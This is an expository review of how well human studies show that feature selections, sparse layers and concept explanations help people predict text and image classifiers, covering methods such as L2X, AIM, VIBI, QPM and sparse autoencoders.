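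### The first human test

Chen and colleagues applied L2X to a small neural network that classified the sentiment of IMDb film reviews with about 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw ten selected words from each of 500 reviews and inferred the sentiment. Selected words that were next to each other in the review, such as "not good at all", stayed together on the screen. The average of several workers' answers for each review matched the classifier's output 84.4% of the time.

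In another version, workers saw one selected sentence instead of ten words, and their answers matched the classifier's 77.4% of the time. The classifier was different too, so this result doesn't show that words explain better than sentences. The first network processed a review as a sequence of words, while the second built a representation of each sentence and then combined them.

Chen and colleagues noted that 84.4% was higher than the accuracy of people who read the full reviews, which they gave as 83.3%, and concluded that the words could help people understand the model's behavior. The 83.3% came from a separate experiment by Yang and colleagues (2018), so the 1.1-point difference could easily come from the participants, the reviews or the instructions. Chen and colleagues reported no human results for random words or for another method's selections, so their test can't show how much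 L2X's choice of words helped.

The score also depends on how researchers treat selections that suggest no clear sentiment. Workers labeled some reviews "neutral", and Chen and colleagues counted these as neither positive nor negative when they computed accuracy. They did not report how many reviews were neutral or say clearly whether they left them out of the total. If 50 of the 500 reviews were neutral and left out, a score of 84.4% would mean 380 correct answers out of 450. The same 380 answers would score 76% if all 500 reviews were counted.

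### Repeating the test with other methods

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, avoided this problem by asking participants to guess at random when the words were unclear. Twenty employees of Tencent, the Chinese technology company where most of the researchers worked, judged 500 reviews, seeing only ten words from each. The new method differs from L2X in two main ways. Its selector receives the classifier's output as well as the review, and another network is trained to predict that output from the words left out. The selector is trained to make this prediction as hard as possible, so that it doesn't leave out important words.

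With this method, the employees' answers matched the classifier's output 93.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% for L2X and 84.0% for LIME. With SHAP they matched it only 53.2% of the time, close to chance. The classifier itself did no better with SHAP's ten words, giving its original output only 50.2% of the time when the researchers blanked out the rest of the review.

*An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) presented AIM, which combines LIME's approach with L2X's. One network learns which words to keep when making altered copies of a review. Another learns from all the reviews to produce weights like those LIME has to fit separately for each review. Thirty university students inferred the sentiment of 50 reviews from the ten words each method selected. They were right 90.10% of the time with AIM, 84.13% with LIME and 83.03%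 with L2X.

Vo and colleagues scored these answers against the true label and used only reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. They also left out "neutral / can't decide" answers, which were 8.41% of answers for AIM, 12.22% for L2X and 19.22% for LIME. Counting those answers as failures lowers the scores to about 83% for AIM, 73% for L2X and 68% for LIME. AIM still scores highest, but L2X is now about five points above LIME instead of one point below.

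| Study | Participants | Unclear selections | L2X | LIME | Study's new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers | In neither class | 84.4% | not reported | L2X itself |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 Tencent employees | Random guess | 83.5% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Vo and colleagues | 30 students | Left out | 83.0% | 84.1% | 90.1% |

The figures for L2X are similar even though each study used a different classifier, different participants and a different rule for unclear selections. The later methods have less support, because the only human result for each comes from the researchers who invented it.

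### Fewer words, and a harder task

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats explanation as a communication game in which an explainer sends a few words from a text to a "layperson", who tries to guess the classifier's output. The layperson can be a person or a simple program. Treviso and Martins trained one explainer together with such a program to make the guesses correct as often as possible, then replaced the program with people. Two people judged 200 film reviews, and two others judged 200 pairs of sentences. All four saw the selected words as a shuffled cloud.

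On film reviews, people predicted the classifier's output correctly 96.75% of the time with this explainer, which showed them only 2.7 words on average. For one positive review, it showed only "great excellent". Accuracy was 89.25% with five words chosen by attention, the classifier's own internal weighting of the words, and 73.50% with five words chosen using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word.

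The results were very different for sentence pairs. The classifier had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. People saw the whole second sentence but only a few words from the first. With the jointly trained explainer, they matched the classifier 58% of the time, against 72% with attention, and marked 65% of their answers as unsure. A few words are often not enough for this task because the answer depends on how the words fit together. In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a white shirt and the second a man in a black shirt, so they contradicted each other. One method selected "Asian", "white", "male" and "children" from the first sentence, but people can't tell from the word cloud that "white" refers to the shirt.

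The program that had trained alongside the explainer matched the classifier on 93.5% of the same pairs. The words therefore contained a lot of information about the output, but in a form that people couldn't use. One possible reason is that the explainer and the program had developed a partly private code. Treviso and Martins had foreseen this risk, so they banned common words such as "the" from the messages and usually hid the classifier's output from the explainer by the end of training. On film reviews, the more often the explainer saw the output, the better the program did and the narrower the explainer's vocabulary became. But the vocabulary for sentence pairs stayed broad, and Treviso and Martins concluded that the task needs more sophisticated explainers.

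Even the film-review result comes from only two people's answers. None of the four human tests on film reviews reported a score for randomly chosen words. Treviso and Martins did give random words to their program, and with ten words per review its answers matched the classifier's on 67% of film reviews. Some of the success of any ten-word selection therefore comes from showing ten words, whichever words they are.

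### Why a correct guess is weak evidence of understanding

People could do well in all these film-review tests just by recognizing sentiment, because the classifiers were usually right about it. Someone who always gave the true label would score roughly 90%, so people could have reached L2X's 84.4% without learning anything about the classifier.

The two highest scores suggest that people repeated some of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier in the Tencent study was right on 88.6% of test reviews, so someone who always gave the true label would match it about 89% of the time. The employees matched it 93% of the time. The evidence from Treviso and Martins is clearer. With their jointly trained explainer, people gave the classifier's answer 96.75% of the time but the true answer only 89.25% of the time, so they must have repeated its mistakes in at least 7.5% of their judgments. The classifier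 was wrong on about 8% of the full test set, so people seem to have repeated nearly all its mistakes.

So the words conveyed the classifier's output even when it was wrong, but that doesn't mean people understood the mistakes. In both studies, the selector could use the classifier's output at least part of the time when choosing words, so it could pick words that supported a wrong output. Readers who agreed with that output would not know it was wrong.

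A selection can teach people more when they see it alongside the full review. Vo and colleagues give the example of a negative review that recommends a bad action film to people who are "into great trash", praises its "great moustaches" and calls it "a great party tape". The classifier labeled it positive, and AIM's selected words included "great" three times, as well as "best" and "nirvana". A developer who saw the selection beside the review could suspect that the classifier responds to words of praise even when they are ironic, and test the idea on other ironic reviews. The students could not have discovered this because they saw only the selected words, and Vo and colleagues had removed every review that the classifier got wrong.

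The selected words can also depend on the selector's settings. Vo and colleagues trained L2X to select different numbers of words and compared its choices for an enthusiastic review of a dance show. L2X included "amazing" when it selected five words, left it out when it selected ten, and ranked it ninth when it selected 20. The classifier and the review were the same each time, so a reader who took each list as a ranking of what mattered to the classifier would reach conflicting conclusions.

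None of the four tests asked people to predict the classifier's output for altered reviews or for new reviews shown without an explanation, as Hase and Bansal did when they tested LIME.

### When the choice of words is a code

The objective behind L2X can reward the kind of code that Jethani and colleagues warned about. In the made-up review, the selector could pick "the" and "is" to signal an output of 80% positive. For a review with an output of 10% positive, it could pick "and" and "is". All three words occur in most reviews, so the selector could nearly always use this code. The predictor would learn what each pair stands for, and its estimate for the made-up review would be exactly 80%. "The" and "is" would then score −0.72, beating the −0.79 of "but" and "superb", even though neither word describes the film.

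Jethani and colleagues proved that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, one selected feature is enough to encode the answer. If the method also penalizes longer selections, the best-scoring solution never selects more than one feature. They also showed this in practice on images of handwritten digits, where L2X reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel.

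A related flaw leads the selector to omit features that determine which other features matter. For example, a classifier might judge a review by words such as "scary" if the review contains "horror", and by words such as "funny" if it doesn't. The selector can pick "scary" and leave out "horror", because the predictor can infer which rule applies from the choice of "scary". A person studying these selections would not find out that the classifier has two rules.

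Jethani and colleagues propose a way to stop the predictor from learning the code. They train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random selections that keep each feature with a 50% chance, regardless of the review's content. These selections contain no code, so EVAL-X has to learn how the words themselves relate to the label. Given "the" and "is", which occur in positive and negative reviews alike, its estimate would be about 50%. The coded selection's score would fall to −1.00, and "but" and "superb" would again score higher. EVAL-X evaluates selections that another method has already made. A companion method, REAL-X, uses the same kind of predictor to train the selector, so that using a code brings no advantage.

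The further network in Liang and colleagues' method serves the same purpose. If the selector kept only "the" and "is", that network could still predict the output from the unselected word "superb", and the selector would lose points. When Liang and colleagues removed the network, a newly trained program recovered the classifier's output from the selected words 99.3% of the time, but the classifier itself gave its original output from the same words only 78.3% of the time. The gap suggests that the program had learned a code. With the network restored, the figures were 98.7% and 98.5%. A researcher who looked only at the trained program's scores would have preferred the version without the network.

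People's success with L2X's selections from film reviews suggests that most contained real evidence of sentiment. Some may still have contained a code or left out words like "horror".

### How people misread highlighted words

Even an accurate explanation can mislead if people misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this by giving every word in 150 short review sentences a random importance score and coloring higher-scoring words more strongly. Fifty crowdworkers rated, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. The strength of the color gave them the answer, so nothing else should have affected their ratings.

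The 7,500 ratings also depended on word length, sentence length, capitalization, sentiment strength and how far the participant had got in the experiment. People rated short words as less important than their color indicated, perhaps because they have a smaller colored area. Replacing the colors with bar charts removed the effect of word length. A selection without scores avoids the need to judge shades, but Schuff and colleagues point out that it can still be ambiguous. A reader may take the marked words as a full summary of what determined the output, or as a few pieces of evidence among many.

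People may also invent reasons for a selection. According to Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, participants in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues made up incorrect explanations of why randomly highlighted words were predictive. If people can find reasons for random words, a selection making sense to them is poor evidence that it is right.

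Qu and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a word matters to a classifier but seems to count toward the wrong label. They trained simple classifiers that give each word a fixed weight on Amazon product reviews. In reviews of car products, "problems" counted as evidence of a positive review because customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counted as evidence of a negative review because customers usually mention fit only when a part doesn't fit.

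Three hundred people each judged four such words, which Qu and colleagues had deliberately picked to be puzzling. For each word, participants decided which sentiment it predicted, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The fifty people who saw only the word chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than guessing. We can't generalize from these words to ordinary selections, but the result shows that people can be told a word is important and still have no idea of its effect.

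The other participants, in five groups of fifty, had one or two tools to help them:

- A pie chart showed how many of the training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. People who had only this chart chose the right sentiment significantly more often, but they still struggled to describe realistic situations and did not find the tool significantly more helpful or trustworthy than having none.
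- A list of example reviews helped people describe situations but did not significantly improve their choice of sentiment. The list had 25 positive and 25 negative reviews whatever the true proportions, so it gave no hint of which use was more common.
- A list of typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes", improved both the choice of sentiment and the descriptions.

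Participants did best when they had the pie chart and either the examples or the phrases, but they were no more confident than people without any tools.

The pie chart shows the answer to the sentiment question, so the descriptions are better evidence of understanding. These descriptions improved when people saw the word in context, which a short list of words removes. Like "Posting" in the newsgroup example, "problems" would do badly in a test of human accuracy. But it could be one of the most useful words for understanding a classifier that relies on it, if people also see how reviewers use it.

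### Selections for language models

Recent work applies the same idea to language models, whose inputs can be much longer and whose answers often depend on several facts. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that lets users choose which words to group into one feature. It deletes different combinations of these groups from the input, collects ten responses from the language model for each version, and uses SHAP to score how much each group affects the answer. Users can then check the scores by removing the highest-scoring groups first and seeing how quickly the answer changes.

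In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who didn't eat raw meat. The restaurant's only dish was steak tartare, and the model correctly advised against it. A user first scored whole sentences, then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish". The phrases with the relevant facts got high scores, and the user concluded that the model had followed the correct reasoning. The scores don't establish this, because they show only that these phrases affected the answer, not whether the model combined the facts as a person would.

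Boyle and colleagues asked ten people to make explanations with the tool, for tasks that ranged from judging the sentiment of reviews to answering questions about long texts. Four people who work with AI then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen, and chose the most helpful. MExGen starts with large blocks of text and divides the most important ones further. The four chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. They chose the human-made explanation most often, 75% of the time, for questions that required combining several facts.

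Grouping words into phrases might solve the problem people had with the sentence pairs, where selecting single words lost the connections between them. Hong and Roth's experiment is consistent with this, since a selected sentence helped their language-model judge but a selected word did not. However, the CafGa study measured only preferences and self-rated understanding. Its ten users rated the tool about 6 out of 7 for helping them understand the language model, but the study didn't test whether they could predict the model's next answer.

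## Does using fewer internal features make a network easier to predict?

Wong and colleagues changed the network so that it used only a few deep features to recognize each class, whereas selecting words from a review leaves the classifier unchanged. People who saw five of those features identified the network's highest-scoring image 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the original network and 33% for guessing. They weren't told which class the scores were for, so unlike the people who read words from film reviews, they couldn't succeed just by knowing the right label. But the result comes from one network whose features are unusually easy to picture, and later work that cut the number of features to five per class relied mainly on computed scores instead of participants.

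### Refitting the last layer

ResNet-50, the image classifier in these experiments, turns each photograph into 2,048 deep features. ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the decision layer has about two million weights. Wong and colleagues kept the deep features exactly as they were, discarded the decision layer and fitted a new one with the elastic net, a statistical method that penalizes weights for differing from zero. To predict a single number, the elastic net chooses the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimize:

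(1/2N) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ × [α × Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) × Σⱼ βⱼ²]

N is the number of training images, xᵢⱼ is the value of deep feature j for image i, and yᵢ is the correct output. Each feature is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The first part of the formula measures the error, and the second part is the penalty. λ sets the penalty's overall strength, and α sets the balance between absolute values and squares. For a classifier, a measure of classification error replaces the squared error, and each class has its own weights.

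The absolute-value penalty removes features. If the features are uncorrelated, the elastic net takes the weight a feature would have without a penalty, moves it toward zero by λα (stopping at zero), and divides the result by 1 + λ(1 − α). With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.36, while a weight of 0.08 becomes exactly 0, so the class no longer uses that feature.

The squared penalty shrinks weights without removing them, and it spreads weight across features that carry the same information. Suppose two deep features are identical and need a combined weight of 1. The absolute values add up to 1 whether one feature gets all the weight or each gets half, so the absolute-value penalty is the same either way. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the squared penalty is smaller for an even split. The squared penalty therefore makes the solution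 unique, but it can also keep near-duplicates that a person would rather leave off a short list.

A larger λ gives a sparser layer, usually with lower accuracy, so Wong and colleagues fitted the layer for 100 values of λ. They started with the smallest value that makes every weight zero and lowered it in steps to a thousandth of that, initializing each fit with the previous solution. This series of layers is called the regularization path. More features enter as λ falls, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the order in which they enter indicates how useful they are. They wrote a faster program to fit the layers, which computed the full path for ImageNet in about six hours on one graphics processor. From each path they chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was no more than 5% below the best.

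### The cost in accuracy

The sparse layer was accurate with about 20 deep features per ImageNet class instead of 2,048. The table shows the accuracy of the original and sparse layers, first with all their features and then with only the most heavily weighted ones (ten per class for images and five for text). Places-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of scene. The text classifiers are versions of BERT, a 2018 language model.

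| Network and task | Original, all features | Sparse, all features | Original, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training | 74.03% | 72.24% | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.23% | 59.99% | 28.99% | 45.82% |
| Places-10, standard training | 83.30% | 77.40% | 83.60% | 77.40% |
| Film-review sentiment | 91.51% | 90.37% | 53.10% | 90.37% |
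| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 82.47% | 55.35% | 82.33% |
| Insulting comments | 72.72% | 77.14% | 50.00% | 75.80% |

Sparsity cost less than two percentage points on most of these tasks, about six on Places-10, and improved accuracy on insults.

The last two columns show results for a simpler alternative, leaving the network unchanged and listing its most heavily weighted features. For film reviews, the original layer's top five features were barely better than chance, while the remaining features alone reached 91.28%. Someone who studied only the top five would have learned almost nothing about how that network classifies reviews. The sparse layer's top five gave the same accuracy as all its features. Places-10 was an exception, because the original layer was as accurate with ten features as with all of them.

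### Choosing the image the network scores highest

To find out whether sparsity helps people, Wong and colleagues ran a relative simulation test on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They created 1,000 tasks per layer, ten for each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Each task showed participants five deep features that the layer used to recognize the class, with their weights rescaled to run from 0 to 100, but not the name of the class. Since deep features have no names, participants saw a "feature visualization" of each, a synthetic image adjusted to activate the feature as strongly as possible.

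Participants then chose which of three photographs best matched the five patterns. The correct answer was the one the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the hidden class. Random photographs would usually be unrelated to the class, so Wong and colleagues took one from the top 0.01% of test images by that probability, one from the 98th to 99th percentiles, and one from the 90th to 95th.

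| Tasks | Original layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| Correct photograph belongs to the hidden class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| Correct photograph belongs to another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

The margins of error are about 3 points for all tasks and 4 to 5 points for the two subsets. People did about as well as chance (33.33%) with the original layer and were right nearly twice as often with the sparse layer.

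The last row of the table is the most informative. The averages imply that in about six tasks out of ten, the photograph the network responded to most strongly was not from the hidden class. Identifying the object was not enough to answer these tasks, but people still got 57% of them right with the sparse layer. They must have used the patterns to judge what the network would respond to.

Five people did each task, and Wong and colleagues calculated these figures from the group's majority vote, weighted by each person's confidence. Voting tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so a person working alone might score lower.

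### What the comparison leaves open

The sparse layer in this test used an average of 39.18 features per class, so it was not the one with about 20. Its accuracy was 57.65%, compared with 61.23% for the original layer. Participants saw only about an eighth of the features behind each class. They might have done better with the full list, or it might have overwhelmed them.

Wong and colleagues drew the five features at random from all those with more than 5% of the largest weight, which probably favored the sparse layer. The original layer has 2,048 features per class and is likely to have many more above that threshold, so five random ones will usually account for a smaller part of its decision. A harder test for the sparse layer would be to show people the original layer's five most heavily weighted features. The accuracy table suggests that these would still be less informative, since this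 network's top ten features gave 28.99% accuracy with the original layer and 45.82% with the sparse one. But they didn't test this on people, so we don't know how much of the 27-point gain they could have achieved by choosing better features from the original layer.

The network was also unusual because it had undergone adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters the training images to cause misclassifications and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Networks trained this way tend to have features whose visualizations people can recognize. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations for standard networks are often hard to understand. The result may therefore not hold for their standard ImageNet network, which was about 13 points more accurate.

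Choosing among three photographs is also easier than predicting which of 1,000 classes the network will output. To predict the class, a person would have to compare the features of many classes, but participants saw only one class at a time.

### Finding biases in image classifiers

In a second experiment, this time with a standard ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues looked for spurious correlations, meaning patterns in an object's surroundings that a network uses to recognize the object. For each layer, they picked 1,000 pairs of classes that relied on the same deep feature and found the three photographs from each class that activated that feature most. In one task, for example, participants saw three xylophones and three ice lollies. They said whether the six photographs shared a pattern, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings.

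Participants found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the original layer, and they placed a smaller share of those patterns in the surroundings. The comparison matters because people may see a pattern in almost any six photographs, just as Schuff and colleagues' participants found reasons for random words. But agreeing on a pattern doesn't prove that the feature responds to it. If the photographs all show something red and round, the feature could respond to either property.

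Wong and colleagues checked some of the patterns by editing photographs. Participants had noticed a chain-link fence in pictures of ballplayers and water in pictures of snorkels. Adding a fence to photographs of other things made the network with the sparse layer output "ballplayer", and adding water made it output "snorkel". Some of the edits also caused errors with the original layer. These tests show that the patterns affect the output, but Wong and colleagues reported only a few hand-picked examples.

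### Explaining the network's errors

The third experiment concerned mistakes by the adversarially trained network with its sparse layer. For each misclassified image, Wong and colleagues scored every deep feature by how much it favored the wrong class over the right one:

γᵢ = (weight for the wrong class − weight for the right class) × activation of feature i

Setting just the highest-scoring feature to zero corrected 5,673 of the errors (26%). Wong and colleagues sampled 1,330 of these images and showed participants each one with two feature visualizations. One showed the feature that most favored the right class. The other showed either the feature responsible for the error or, as a control, a random feature. Participants did not know the right class, the network's output, or that there had been an error. They chose which patterns matched the image and which matched best.

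| Second feature shown | Matches the image | Matches better than the right class's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature responsible for the error | 70.70% | 60.12% |
| Random feature | 16.63% | 10.58% |

So people could usually see in the image the pattern that had misled the network. In one example, the network failed to recognize maracas without red tips, and a developer could add more photographs of such maracas to the training data. The experiment is less informative about sparsity because it had no comparison with the original layer. It also covered only errors that a single feature could explain, and it doesn't show that people could find the errors.

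### Language results from word clouds and edited sentences

The language experiments in Wong and colleagues' paper had no participants. The researchers described each deep feature with a word cloud of the 30 words that, according to LIME, activated it most, and inspected the clouds themselves.

The sparse layer made bias easier to see in a classifier of toxic comments. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that this layer used as evidence of toxicity, but only 7.5% of those for the original layer's top ten features. Other developers had trained a second classifier to remove this bias. Identity words made up 43% of its word clouds for features that counted against toxicity, which suggested that it had learned the opposite bias.

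Wong and colleagues tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of comments that the second classifier, with its sparse layer, had correctly called toxic. The classifier then called 74.4% of them non-toxic. With its original layer, it called 62.2% of the same edited comments non-toxic, though they don't report how many it called non-toxic before the edit. The selected features led the researchers to a flaw they could confirm by experiment. They did not test whether anyone else would have spotted it from the same word clouds.

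For sentiment, a program took a positive word that activated one of the layer's deep features and replaced it with a word that had the opposite effect on that feature. For instance, "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis". These swaps reversed the output 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the original one. At least for a program, the sparse layer's features were a better guide to which words would change the output.

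### Five features per class

Several later classifiers use far fewer features. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) argue that a person can follow a decision only if it depends on very few features, and they aim for an average of five per class. They cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller for the claim that people can consider seven things at once, give or take two.

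With five features per class, the elastic net's accuracy on ImageNet falls to 58.0%. Norrenbrock and colleagues first select 50 of the 2,048 deep features for the whole network and fit a sparse layer to them, which gives only 44.8%. They then train the rest of the network further so that the 50 features adapt, and accuracy rises to 72.8%. They also reward the network for using features that respond to different parts of the image.

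Their later methods simplify the links between features and classes. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) lets a feature count for a class, against it, or not at all. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five features with equal weight, so the score for a class is the sum of five activations. A single optimization chooses the features and assigns them to classes. It favors features that correlate with their classes, avoids choosing similar features, and never gives two classes the same five. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that makes many similar classes share four of their five features, so that a person can see exactly which feature separates them.

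| Classifier, based on ResNet-50 | Features in total (ImageNet) | Features per class | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% |
| Elastic net only | 1,627 | 5 | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| *Take 5* | 50 | 5 | 72.7% | 84.5% |
| *Q-SENN* | 50 | 5 | 74.3% | 84.7% |
| *QPM* | 50 | 5 | 74.2% | 85.1% |
| *CHiQPM* | 50 | 5 | 75.3% | 85.3% |

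These figures come from the comparisons in the two 2025 papers, so the results for *Take 5* differ slightly from the original ones.

A network that uses fewer internal features may well be easier to predict. In one *QPM* classifier, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in a feature for the head. Someone who knew this could predict that the network would confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show photographs where it does.

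However, the main evaluations in *Take 5*, *QPM* and *CHiQPM* use computed measures, such as whether a feature is clearly on or off and whether similar bird species have similar features, rather than testing this on people. The appeal to Miller can't replace such tests, because being able to keep five things in mind is of little use to someone who can't tell what the five things are. For example, one feature in *QPM* distinguishes two species of cowbird by their red eyes but responds to other things in less similar birds, so a person who learned "red eye" from the cowbirds would make wrong predictions about those other birds.

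### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the number of features that people saw. The features were concepts, such as "bed" or "sink", that people had labeled in photographs. They fitted a weighted sum of these concepts to match the output of a scene-recognition network as closely as possible. One explanation for "bedroom" had 37 concepts, with weights such as +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table.

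The researchers recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, participants in these groups marked which concepts were present, and their answers updated the on-screen scores of four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the network would output. The fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

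| Explanation | Concepts recognized, of those present | Median time per photograph | Accuracy at predicting the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy using the class that scored highest on the concepts each person had marked. They had kept only photographs for which the correct concepts gave the network's output, so marking every concept correctly would have given 100% accuracy. People fell about 35 points short because they overlooked concepts or marked ones that weren't there.

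Using fewer concepts saved people time and helped them recognize the concepts, but it barely changed how well they predicted the network. Their predictions were also only slightly better with concepts than with example images. The groups were too small to settle either comparison. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of 8 concepts over example images runs from about −9 to +18 points.

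Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, a limit based largely on people's preferences. When participants saw the accuracy of explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Nobody tried to predict the network with more than 32, so the study doesn't show that people's predictions get much worse beyond that point. It does suggest that people would struggle with some existing methods, which use hundreds of concepts or more.

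A short list of concept names can also mislead, because the names can depend heavily on the photographs used to find them. Ramaswamy and colleagues used an automatic method to label 123 of the network's internal units twice, each time with a different set of labeled photographs. Sixty units got very different names, including one that was "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second.

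### Predicting where a feature will activate

Sparse autoencoders are another way to obtain internal features that people might recognize. Colin, Oliver and Serre (*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, 2026) tested whether people can predict where in an image such a feature will be active. They trained a sparse autoencoder, usually with 7,680 features, on the last layer of each of six image networks. They then took one image from each of many broad categories and, for each image, kept the three features that mattered most to the network's output.

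The 228 participants, about 40 per network, saw a synthetic visualization of a feature, photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. A score of 50% means the feature was no more active at that spot than on average across the photograph, and higher scores mean it was more active.

| Network | What it learned from | Location score | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people about broad similarity |
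|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labeled images | 86.0% | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S | Labeled images | 80.3% | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80.0% | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7% | 78.2% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4% | 80.0% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0% | 84.0% | 41.9% |

People did better than chance with all six networks, so the features were at least partly recognizable. But they only had to identify where a feature was active. To predict the network's output, they would also need to know which features are active and how they combine. If most features respond to objects rather than backgrounds, someone who always clicked on the main object might also score above 50%. Because Colin and colleagues didn't test ordinary deep features, we can't tell whether the sparse autoencoders made the networks easier to understand.

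Colin and colleagues also asked why some networks have more recognizable features than others. Higher accuracy didn't seem to help, and neither did agreement with people about which of several nearly identical images are most alike. The location score did correlate with agreement about broad similarity, measured by asking which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.84, p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that training networks to group objects as people do would make their features more recognizable, because it is one of three correlations tested across only six networks.

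## Do selected image regions help people predict an image classifier?

Highlighted regions help people when a classifier relies on something in an unexpected place, such as the background of a photograph. They help much less when people need to know which property of an object the classifier uses, because the same region contains the object's color, shape and texture. The early papers on learned selectors can't show whether regions help people predict a classifier, because their image tests either had no participants or collected ratings instead of predictions.

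### Four patches of a handwritten digit

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on images as well as film reviews. They trained a small network that told handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy, and they divided each image into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. L2X selected four patches per image, about 8% of its area. When the researchers set all other pixels to zero, the network still gave its original output for 95.8% of the images, compared with about 50% for guessing.

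This result doesn't depend on the kind of code that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X's selections, because the network being explained was never trained alongside the selector. But Chen and colleagues reported no human accuracy for images, and we can't infer it from the network's score. Black pixels normally have the value zero, so for the network, an all-black patch that L2X selected is the same as a patch it left out. A person who sees the black patch marked as selected, though, learns that there is no stroke there, which could be the best evidence that the digit is a 3.

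### Predictions for reviews, ratings for digits

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, did use human judges for both reviews and digits. Their learned selector, VIBI, adds a penalty to L2X's objective:

maximize I(T; Y) − β × I(X; T)

X is the input, T is the selected part of it, and Y is the classifier's output. The first term is the same as in L2X. The second penalizes selections for the information they carry about the input, so that the selector keeps only what is needed. β sets the balance between the two, and setting it to zero gives L2X. In Bang and colleagues' example, a film review uses "great" many times, and they would prefer the selection "great, thought-provoking" to the repetitive "great, great".

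The program can't calculate I(X; T) directly, so it penalizes the selector for choosing positions with probabilities that differ from a fixed default. This penalty ignores which words are in those positions, so it can't directly detect a repeated "great". The penalty might discourage codes, since a code works by making the choice of positions depend on the input, but the human tests did not examine this.

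For the text test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five words from each film review and judged whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. Bang and colleagues used only reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, 200 for VIBI and 100 for each of the other methods, and five workers judged each review. With VIBI, people matched the classifier 44.7% of the time, the highest rate of any method tested. The supplement to the 2019 version of the paper breaks down the answers, and the last column below is calculated from that breakdown. The saliency method scores features using gradients.

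| Method | Matched the classifier | Opposite sentiment | Neutral | Matched, leaving out neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65% |
| Saliency | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66% |

People shown VIBI's words chose positive or negative more often, but when they did, they were wrong more often than with any other method. If everyone who answered "neutral" had guessed between positive and negative, all four methods would have scored between 55% and 59%, so VIBI's lead comes from counting neutral answers as failures. The results for L2X are far below the 83% to 84% that people reached in the three studies that showed ten words, perhaps partly because five words are often too few.

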